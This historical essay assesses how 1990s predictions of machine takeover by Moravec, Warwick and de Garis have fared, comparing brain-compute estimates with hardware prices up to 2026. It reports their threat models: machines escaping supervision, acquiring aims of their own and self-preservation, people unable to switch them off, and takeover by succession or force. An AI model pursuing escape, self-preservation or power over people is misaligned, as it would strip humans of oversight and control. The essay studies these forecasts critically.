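# How 1990s Robotics-Era Predictions of Machine Takeover Have Fared

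## Who made the predictions, and the argument they shared

In the 1990s a few researchers who built robots and artificial brains predicted that machines would match human intelligence within decades and then displace humanity as the dominant power on Earth. The best known were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh; Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England; and Hugo de Garis, who led a group building artificial brains at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, Japan. All three wrote for the public as well as for colleagues and dated at least some of their predictions. Some of those dates have passed, while others run to the middle of this century.

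The three men described what is usually called a takeover, in which machines gain lasting power over humanity's future, by whatever route. They felt very differently about it. Moravec looked forward to it as a handover to humanity's heirs. Warwick expected people to end up as livestock or pets. De Garis thought that superintelligent machines might exterminate humanity, and that people would go to war over whether to build them.

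### Cybernetics, symbolic AI and robotics

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) sorted the postwar attempts to build thinking machines into separate lines of work. One of these, cybernetics, used simple electronic circuits to imitate small nervous systems. Its machines learned to recognise simple patterns, and its turtle-like robots found their own way to lighted hutches to recharge. Warwick worked in this tradition. In *Professor cyborg* (1999), he defined cybernetics to Salon as "communication and control in human and machines".

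Researchers in symbolic AI, which Moravec called simply Artificial Intelligence, ignored nervous systems and tried to program reasoning directly. They wrote down facts and rules as symbols, and a large computer worked through them. By 1965 such programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The results were a shock because the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether.

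Moravec concluded that reasoning is easier for computers than perceiving and moving, an observation later writers named Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. He therefore favored robotics, since robots have to see and move in the physical world. He thought robotics could add abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order animals had acquired them. He considered copying real nervous systems too slow, because examining a brain in detail is tedious. Symbolic AI, he estimated, had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem.

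Moravec also dismissed neural networks, listing them in 1991 among the "well publicized fads" of the previous decade. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training process adjusts those numbers until the program does its task well, so nobody has to write the rules. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and such models are the core of the chatbots and AI agents of the 2020s. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a score, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moravec did expect to need something like reinforcement learning. He planned to give his later robots "pain" and "pleasure" programs that would lower or raise the weight of whatever choice the robot had just made.

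### Moravec and the five-hour room

Moravec's pessimism about perception came from experience. For the Stanford doctorate he began in 1973, he programmed the Stanford Cart, a robot the size of a card table, to cross cluttered rooms using only a television camera. The Cart slid its camera from side to side, photographed the scene from several positions and sent the pictures by radio to a mainframe computer. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979* explains, the program then picked out a few dozen corners of objects and used how much each one shifted between pictures to calculate its distance. It planned a path around the objects, drove the Cart one metre and started again. The computer ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), and each metre took ten minutes or more.

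In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) reported that the Cart had completed several indoor runs of 20 metres, each with three or four swerves and each lasting about five hours. Outdoors, it got round two obstacles and hit the third, partly because the shadows moved while the computer was processing. This performance was the state of the art. Fifteen years later, in a *Wired* interview, Moravec remembered the distance as 90 feet, a figure that is still repeated, although the distance in his thesis is equivalent to 66 feet.

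In 1980 Moravec became director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. Refining the Cart's method made it about ten times faster and ten times more accurate, but it still failed suddenly and completely when several small errors happened to agree. In 1984 he switched to cheap ultrasonic range finders and had the robot map the space around it instead of picking out objects. To his surprise, the new robot navigated reliably. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography* lists the two books that made him known outside the field, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998), and the company Seegrid, which he co-founded in 2003 to commercialise free-ranging robots.

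Platt's 1995 *Wired* interview with Moravec, *Superhumanism*, gives the fullest short account of what he expected. Moravec predicted that by about 2040 robots would be as intelligent as people and would do every job better. People would live in comfort on taxes paid by automated companies. Meanwhile, machines working in space would escape supervision, evolve far beyond their makers and eventually want the Earth's materials for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, adding that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He did not regard this as extinction, since the robots would be "a continuation of us". He put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more. Moravec was cheerful about this future, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

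### Warwick and the Seven Dwarfs

Warwick left school at 16 for an apprenticeship at British Telecom, took his degrees later, and became a professor at Reading in 1988. His best-known machines were the Seven Dwarfs, a set of small wheeled robots with ultrasonic sensors. They learned by trial and error not to bump into walls, and they could flock or follow a leader. One learned to move around a pen in Reading and then trained a second robot, in Buffalo, New York, over the Internet. Warwick told Salon that the demonstration was fairly simple, but he thought it important that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do".

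*The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998), a newspaper profile, described a robot that was supposed to run a half-marathon behind Warwick by following an infrared signal from a pack at his waist. Infrared light from the sun confused it at the start, and it set off in the opposite direction and fell over a kerb. In August 1998 Warwick had a glass capsule of electronics implanted in his arm for nine days, which made doors open and lights come on as he walked through his department. He presented the implant as a first step towards connecting people's brains to machines, which might allow people to keep up with the machines.

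Warwick's book *March of the Machines* appeared in March 1997. In a newspaper article that week, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), he argued that people dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than anything else on it, and that machines would dominate once they became more intelligent than people. He also argued that people would be unable to switch the machines off because by then they would depend on them too heavily, as they already depended on the Internet.

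In a sympathetic review of the book's revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew (1999) objected that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. If intelligence means that, then more intelligent machines will dominate by definition, and the reader learns nothing about whether faster or cleverer computers would do so. The objection seems right. Warwick still needs separate reasons to think that machines good at, say, mathematics would also gain power, and he came closest to giving them in his remarks on dependence and automated weapons.

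### De Garis and the artificial brain

De Garis wanted to evolve a brain instead of designing one. He described the method in an article for Times Higher Education, written shortly before he moved from Kyoto to a laboratory in Brussels in February 2000. The method uses chips that software can rewire. An engineer loads such a chip with random instructions, which produce random circuits, and scores how well each circuit does a task. The computer keeps the best circuits and copies them with small random changes. About 99 percent of the changes make the circuit worse, but occasionally one improves it, and the improved version spreads. After hundreds of generations, this process can produce a circuit that works well and that nobody designed.

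His circuits were small neural networks. A machine built by an American firm was to evolve one network of about a thousand artificial neurons every second, and a human "brain architect" would then decide how to connect tens of thousands of these networks. The first product was to be the brain of a robot kitten. In late 1996 de Garis expected to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001, according to a statement that Broderick (1996) copied to a mailing list in *de Garis brain project*. By the time of the newspaper article, the kitten's brain was planned to have 75 million neurons, and the billion were planned for a second machine that did not yet exist.

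His predictions about takeover are older than this project. He finished *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) in May 1989. In it he coined the word "artilects" for artificial intellects far beyond the human level, and he expected them to become possible in 20 to 50 years, between 2009 and 2039. Such machines would experiment on their own structure, and people would not be able to follow the changes or know whether the machines still cared about them. He expected humanity to split into "Cosmists", who wanted to build artilects, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would resist at any cost. De Garis nevertheless continued building brains, later at Utah State University and at Xiamen University in China.

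### Their contemporaries

Writers outside robotics or at its edges made related arguments. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author at San Diego State University, praised Moravec to Platt as beyond the "wildest extremes" of the other technological optimists. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), by Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI, considered replacing body parts, extending the brain and building successors that think a million times faster than people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with their computers. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a review for *Nature* of Kurzweil's book and Moravec's *Robot*, Casti (1999) thought the two told much the same story. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

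### Six premises

None of the three main authors set out his reasoning as a numbered chain. Their writings nevertheless share one, and it is easier to test in pieces:

1. Brain-equivalent hardware becomes cheap. (Brain-equivalent hardware is a computer as fast as an estimate of the computing that a human brain does, whatever software it runs.)
2. Intelligence follows hardware: once the computers are fast enough, human-level AI arrives soon after.
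3. Robots are the route. Machines get to human intelligence by first learning to see, move and handle things.
4. Machines improve themselves, by doing the research that produces better machines.
5. Machines acquire aims of their own that people cannot contain.
6. People lose power to them.

Human-level AI means a system that does the full range of human intellectual work as well as people do. Moravec's standard also included physical work, since he expected machines to replace people "in every essential task".

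Moravec held all six premises. He extrapolated the speed of computers from decades of data and compared it with his estimate of what a brain does. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of *Robot*, begins by stating that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He was also the one who really believed robots were the route to such machines. In his account, self-improvement comes late, after robots have reached the human level and taken over research along with everything else. He expected machines to develop "a volition and purposes of their own" gradually, as people left more decisions to them. He thought laws written into automated companies could hold for a time, though when Platt pressed him he agreed the arrangement was unstable.

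Warwick cared less about how machines would become intelligent, and his newspaper article contains no estimate of the brain's computing power. He took it as obvious that machines were getting cleverer and that they could expand while the human brain could not. Although he built robots, he was not strongly committed to the third premise. Andrew pointed out that Warwick used "robot" and "machine" interchangeably, and that his worst fears concerned computer networks of the kind that trade on stock markets, which pursue goals too fast for people to check. Warwick told Salon that robots would improve by reprogramming and rebuilding themselves. He worried that machines might be given, or might evolve, the aim of self-preservation.

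De Garis agreed with Moravec about hardware but gave it a different role in his argument. He expected fast, brain-like computers to help engineers and neurophysiologists work out how the brain functions, and intelligence to come from that knowledge and from artificial evolution. Robots hardly mattered to his argument, and he used the kitten to show that brain building was possible. Self-improvement mattered more to him than to either of the others. He did not count an obedient machine as an artilect, however clever it was, and he accepted that people would build such machines safely. He feared machines that rewrite themselves, because they might lose any concern for human beings in the process. He never claimed to know that artilects would turn hostile, but he argued that nobody could rule it out.

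The argument depends on some of its six premises more than others. If intelligence arrives by some path other than robots, the third premise is false but the danger is the same. Hostile aims are not strictly necessary either, since in Moravec's version people lose their place in the economy while the machines are still obedient. But all three authors' arguments require human-level AI, so their predicted dates depend mostly on the first two premises.

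The largest disagreement is hidden in the last premise. Moravec described succession, a takeover in which machines inherit the world as humanity's children and people have no reason to resist. Warwick and de Garis described the danger of forcible takeover, by coercion or war. A chapter of Warwick's book is set in 2050, when machines keep people as labourers, and de Garis's artilects might remove humanity as a pest. De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans is a separate case, because both sides are human. Andrew doubted that force would favour the machines. He wrote that the proper contest is between a breakaway group of machines and human brains working with loyal machines, and on that comparison takeover looks rather less likely.

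Succession and forcible takeover could leave people equally powerless, but they differ in how machines gain control and whether anyone minds. Retellings can easily lose that difference. For example, Moravec's curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists the German edition of *Robot* under a title that means "Computers Seize Power".

### How to score the predictions

Each prediction gets one of four verdicts. It held up if what the author described happened by the date he gave, and it failed if the date passed without it happening. It is not yet due if the date falls after December 2026. It is too vague to score if it has no date, or if people could not agree on what would count as its coming true.

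The verdict on each prediction has to be based on the author's own dated words, not on a publisher's blurb or a later paraphrase. Direct quotations in journalists' reports from the time are good evidence, but the summary around them is only a guide to what the speaker probably said.

Warwick's predicted date for human-level machines varies by source. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported one from a talk Warwick gave to the British Association, which runs Britain's annual science festival. An undated Tech Monitor item gives a very different date, summarising a *Daily Telegraph* story about a talk to the same association, possibly the same one. The publisher of Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) gave a third date.

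| Source | Whose words | What would happen | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, September 1995 | Reporter's paraphrase | A computer matches "some" human thinking abilities within 50 years | 2045 |
| Tech Monitor, undated | Summary of another newspaper's report | Robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years | Unknown |
| Warwick's article, March 1997 | His own | Machines reach a comparable level in the "not too distant future" | None |
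| Description of Warwick's book, March 1997 | Publisher's | Robots could be as intelligent as humans in 10 years | 2007 |
| Salon, October 1999 | Interviewer's paraphrase | Computer brains have roughly the power of human brains in 20 to 30 years | 2019 to 2029 |

Warwick's date for human-level machines is too vague to score. A critic can quote the publisher's date, which passed in 2007 with no such machines in sight, while a defender can quote Connor's, which is still almost two decades off. But matching "some" of the thinking abilities of humans is a very low bar, and in the same talk Warwick said that machines could already beat some of the best chess players in the world. Salon's range includes the present date, December 2026, but it is unclear whether "power" there means computing speed or intelligence. Warwick gave no year in the one passage that he certainly wrote himself.

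Moravec and de Garis are easier to hold to account because they gave dates. De Garis gave 20 to 50 years for artilects and 2001 for the billion neurons. Moravec's 1991 essay assigns a decade to each stage of robot development, ending with robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. His end date changed over the years, and his December 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* has robots only starting to rival human intelligence by 2050. Where his dates conflict, each has to count as a separate prediction from the year he made it.

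## How much computing a brain is worth, and when it became cheap

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explains the two numbers behind Moravec's argument about hardware: how fast a computer must be to do a brain's work, and how quickly that speed was getting cheaper. The second can be checked against price lists, but the first is still an estimate, and some rival estimates are hundreds or thousands of times higher.

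### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do something similar. Besides sensing light, the retina's roughly 100 million neurons detect movement and the boundaries between light and dark. They send the results down the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres. Each fibre carries signals from its own small patch of the scene about ten times a second.

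A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. An instruction is a very small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the answer. The retina's work therefore comes to:

100 instructions × 1 million patches × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that the human brain, at about 1,500 cubic centimetres, has 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second.

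One advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing how neurons work. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Paul Hughes suggested that tiny tubes inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had based his estimate on what the whole retina does, so it already covered every mechanism inside the retina.

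The multiplication by 100,000 is much less certain. Moravec acknowledged in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that most of the brain "remains mysterious" and assumed that the rest of its neurons do about as much computing as those in the visual system. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, had already questioned this assumption in the 1998 discussion. He wrote that the retina is thin, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do far more. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical but said the error could go either way. Because the retina has to be thin enough to let light through, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, or may have had less freedom to find a good design.

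He and Sandberg also disagreed about how to scale from the retina to the whole brain. Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec had done this in the 1980s and reached 10^13, but for *Robot* he switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14. He argued that one large neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of many small ones, and that the evolutionary burden of tissue depends on its volume. But the neuron counts in his 1998 article, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12, so his figure from the 1980s must have included a larger count or some further allowance. The choice between neurons and volume can therefore change the estimate by up to a factor of 100.

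Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

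He estimated memory separately. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he allowed one byte for each, or 100 million megabytes in total. He was pleased that this matched the figure of 100 million MIPS, because computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed.

### Thirty years of revisions

Moravec (2004) recounts the history of these estimates in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers then had computers of 1 MIPS, a million times slower, and his colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought that an effort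 on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million of the new single-chip computers within ten years, for a few billion dollars.

Moravec was bolder at the time than this account suggests. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), first drafted in 1976, he reasoned that a million small computers costing $1,000 each would match a brain. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold over the next five. A billion dollars' worth of machines would then cost a million dollars, "putting human equivalence within reach" by the late 1980s. This prediction failed. By his own later figures, $1,000 still bought only 1 MIPS in 1990, so a million dollars bought about a thousandth of the computing power he needed.

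By the end of the 1970s, Hans Moravec had given up on an AI Apollo programme, but he thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years. That was about right given his estimate at the time of the power needed, since the largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, or several times 10^12 operations per second. Most of these machines were used to design weapons or break codes, and AI researchers did not get to use them.

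*Mind Children* (1988) used the new figure of 10^13 and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Moravec's 2004 account gives a less ambitious prediction, a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The supercomputer arrived early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. Moravec's 1998 article raised the requirement to 10^14 but kept the date, because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had expected. He predicted the necessary power "in home computers before 2030" and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

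### The cost curve

Moravec plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of about 150 calculating machines, from mechanical calculators of 1900 to personal computers of 1997. On his logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but the points curved upwards because growth was speeding up. The computing power a dollar bought doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, so the time needed for that gain fell from 20 years to 10.

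In Moravec's 1999 magazine article, an Apple laptop costing $1,600 provided 500 MIPS, or roughly 310 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same $1,000 takes a little over 18 doublings, which would end in about 2018 if each takes a year, 2027 if each takes 18 months, and 2036 if each takes two years. The prediction of "before 2030" therefore required only the pace of the 1980s, not the faster pace of the 1990s.

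The economist William Nordhaus of Yale University estimated similar growth over the longer run. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he put the growth in performance since 1940 at about 55 percent a year, doubling every 19 months.

Progress since then has been slower than the one-year doubling of the 1990s. Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to do the same arithmetic on many pixels at once. In *Trends in GPU price performance*, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the arithmetic a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chips' performance doubled every 1.67 years at 32-bit precision, the ordinary kind. But their prices also doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar doubled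 roughly every 2.5 years. Growth has recovered somewhat in more recent purchases. For AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI calculated a doubling every 1.7 years, with almost all of the gain coming after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation.

### A graphics card against the target

A graphics card for home computers makes a fair test. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 arithmetic cores running at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card can do up to 21,760 × 2.41 billion × 2, or about 105 trillion, operations per second. The hardware database TechPowerUp gives 104.8 trillion. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory.

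NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. By 2026 it cost at least $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The writer Gwern Branwen equates $1,000 in 1998 with about $2,229 today in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), and the prices below use that rate.

| | Moravec's 1998 target | RTX 5090 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
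| Speed | 100 trillion operations per second | 104.8 trillion | Just reached |
| Memory | 100 trillion bytes | 32 billion bytes | About 3,000 times too small |
| Price in 1998 dollars | $1,000 | About $900 at launch, about $2,200 in 2026 | Reached at launch, then lost |

The price row understates the cost, because Moravec meant a whole computer and the row covers only the card. Prices have also been rising. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen by 35 percent in three months. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that, during a shortage of memory chips, the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost about two and a half times its list price by September. At that price, a buyer got less than half as much arithmetic per dollar as at launch. Moravec's curve of falling costs did not allow for such a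 rise, although the shortage may prove temporary.

The clearest miss is memory, which Moravec expected to keep pace with speed because customers would always spend the next dollar on whichever they lacked. In these chips it has not kept pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory of data-centre GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The RTX 5090 would need between 11 and 12 more doublings to reach 100 trillion bytes, which at that rate would take until the 2060s. Bostrom thought that efficient programs might need only a tenth of the memory, or less, but a tenth would still be about 300 times what the card has. Moravec did note in 1998 that video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, but he did not expect a video processor to be the machine that reached his target.

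The speed arrived on time even though progress had slowed, mainly because the kind of machine changed. Starting from the 1999 laptop, a doubling every 2.46 years would not have delivered 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 until about 2045. A graphics card offers far more arithmetic per dollar than a general-purpose processor, as long as the work suits it. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer, had proposed something similar in the discussion of Moravec's article: adding cheap specialised chips to an ordinary computer. Moravec replied that the advantage of such hardware, including graphics hardware, "may be fleeting". He also expected components based on quantum interference to begin replacing conventional transistors within about a decade, which did not happen. The gains came largely from doing many simple operations at once, often less precisely.

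### Rival estimates of the brain

The estimates here all cover running compute, the computation a system uses while it works, and exclude the computation used to train it. They still vary widely. In 1998, Bostrom accepted Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounding the product to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together and duplicate each other's work.

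Sandberg also counted signals, but between columns of about 100 neurons in the cortex, and got 10^16. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16. In 2005 Bostrom added a much higher figure from Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in detail. Simulating a whole brain that way in real time would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to do a brain's work, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21.

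A factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings. Bostrom expected a doubling every 12 to 18 months, so he thought a factor of ten would add only three to five years. At the rates measured since, it adds between 5.6 years (doubling every 1.7 years) and 8.2 years (doubling every 2.46 years). The last column below applies those two rates to the RTX 5090 at its launch price.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it counts | When about $1,000 (1998 dollars) buys it |
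|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Retina's work, scaled by neurons | 2017 to 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina's work, scaled by volume | 2025 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | Judgement from several methods | 2031 to 2033 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 | Signals between cortical columns | 2036 to 2041 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | Calculations at each connection | 2038 to 2044 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 10^17 | Signals across synapses | 2042 to 2050 |
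| Blue Brain, from Bostrom, 2005 | 2 × 10^19 | Detailed simulation of neurons | 2055 to 2068 |

The later dates are very rough. Bostrom doubted that the trend in computing could predict much beyond 15 years. If prices stay at two and a half times the launch price, every date from 2025 on falls two or three years later.

Price affects how well these predictions held up more than any of this. Bostrom predicted that the world's best supercomputer would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Both predictions were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the first mark by October 2005, and the Summit machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory passed the second in 2018. Kurzweil was only partly right. In Casti's summary, he expected computers to exceed the brain's power within 20 years, and the largest ones did for raw speed. But in his book he predicted that a $1,000 device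 would have that power by 2019, and even the RTX 5090 is about 200 times too slow.

### Are these the same operations?

The comparison treats a computer instruction of 1998, an arithmetic operation on a graphics card and a signal in a brain as the same unit, although they are different. Sandberg complained that MIPS depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec replied that he took his figures from standard test suites, whose results usually agreed within a factor of two. That is a good answer for ordinary computers but a weaker one for a graphics card, because its advertised speed is a peak that few programs reach.

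Moravec ran into this problem in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Moving data between the processors took so long that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. The RTX 5090 is also limited by how fast it can move data. Its memory can deliver about 450 billion 32-bit numbers a second, so the card reaches full speed only if it uses each number more than 200 times before fetching another.

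Whether the card reaches Moravec's target for a brain depends even more on the type of arithmetic. At the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing, the card performs 1.6 trillion operations per second, about a sixtieth of the target. NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion for AI work, which uses much shorter and less precise numbers. That is more than 30 times the target.

The 32-bit figure seems fair for the retina's work. Finding edges means doing the same simple arithmetic at every point of an image, which graphics cards are designed to do. Nobody can say with confidence that the figure is fair for the rest of the brain. Counting neural signals does not solve the problem, since one signal may be equivalent to many instructions or almost none. Moravec had used that kind of count in the 1970s, but by 1998 he rejected it: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

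Moravec predicted that home computers would perform 10^14 operations per second before 2030. They reached that speed about five years early, if arithmetic on a graphics card counts. The deadline has not yet passed for his predictions about memory and a $1,000 price for a complete machine, but the memory prediction looks likely to fail. Gwern calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate", which is fair for the price of arithmetic, but an accurate price forecast does not confirm Moravec's estimate of how much computing a brain does. If a brain's work really takes 10^17 operations per second, he predicted the price of too little computing, and brain-equivalent hardware will not be cheap until the 2040s.

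## Whether intelligence followed the hardware

Cheap computing leads to human-level AI only if someone figures out how to build intelligence with it. Moravec expected that to happen fairly soon after computers became fast enough. His doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought speed was not the problem at all.

### McCarthy's missing ideas

Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that the breakthroughs AI needed would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Three decades later, McCarthy (2007) still thought hardware was not the obstacle, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Those machines ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain.

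McCarthy thought that AI mainly lacked common sense. He complained that many researchers had redefined AI so that people still did part of the work, such as deciding in advance which facts mattered. His 2007 article, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, gives the example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students and practising doctors, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death. McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, because it depended on ideas that nobody had had yet. If he was right, its arrival could not be predicted from trends in computer prices.

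Moravec thought McCarthy and the other founders of symbolic AI had tried to build intelligence using only "the conscious surface of human thought". He told Hanson in 1998 that most of intelligence lay beneath that surface and needed trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge.

Moravec put the case more carefully in *Ripples and Puddles*. A programmer can imitate a brain at different levels of detail. Copying every neuron takes a huge amount of computing but, given a wiring diagram and good models of neurons, not much cleverness. A more abstract program might do the same job on an ordinary computer, but finding it could take geniuses their whole lives, or be beyond human ability. He based his estimate of the brain's computing power on something in between, with short pieces of program each replacing a few hundred neurons. He therefore accepted that McCarthy's small,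 elegant program might exist, but he didn't expect anyone to find it before computers became fast enough to make it unnecessary.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's best evidence was historical. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but Moravec showed that the ones AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. Research groups kept buying cheaper machines as their budgets shrank and their numbers grew. In the 1970s they used large shared computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS. The same speed cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and $1,000 by 1990.

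After 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text needed hand-designed detectors for the parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS the same search would have taken almost five years.

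Chess was the exception to the stall. Computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997 the programs' ratings climbed steadily from 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew about ten-million-fold. Moravec could therefore compare chess, where computers became more powerful and programs improved, with fields where neither happened. This is decent evidence that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, although chess may suit computers better than most kinds of thinking do.

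McCarthy said chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and compared the contests to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. He correctly predicted that programs with better understanding would play as well with far less computation. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

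The phone also undermines Moravec's use of chess to check his brain estimate. That check relied on Kasparov applying about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. At Moravec's rate of 16,000 instructions per position, the phone needed about 320 MIPS, or roughly one 300,000th of his estimate for the whole brain. The fraction depended on the quality of chess software in 1997 and shrank as software improved over the next twelve years, so it could not confirm an estimate of the brain.

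### Objections from the 1990s

The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if computers set the pace, labs shouldn't fire most of their AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in 20 years. If seven-eighths of them were fired, the rest would each have eight times as much computing power and could finish in year 17. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each could finish in year 14. But those ten would have to make all the discoveries that the thousand would have made, and Moravec doubted they could do enough trial and error.

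Here Moravec concedes a good deal to McCarthy, since he makes the date depend on discoveries as well as speed. He added that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers far more computing power. Microsoft began doing so in 2019, when it started funding OpenAI and building supercomputers for it.

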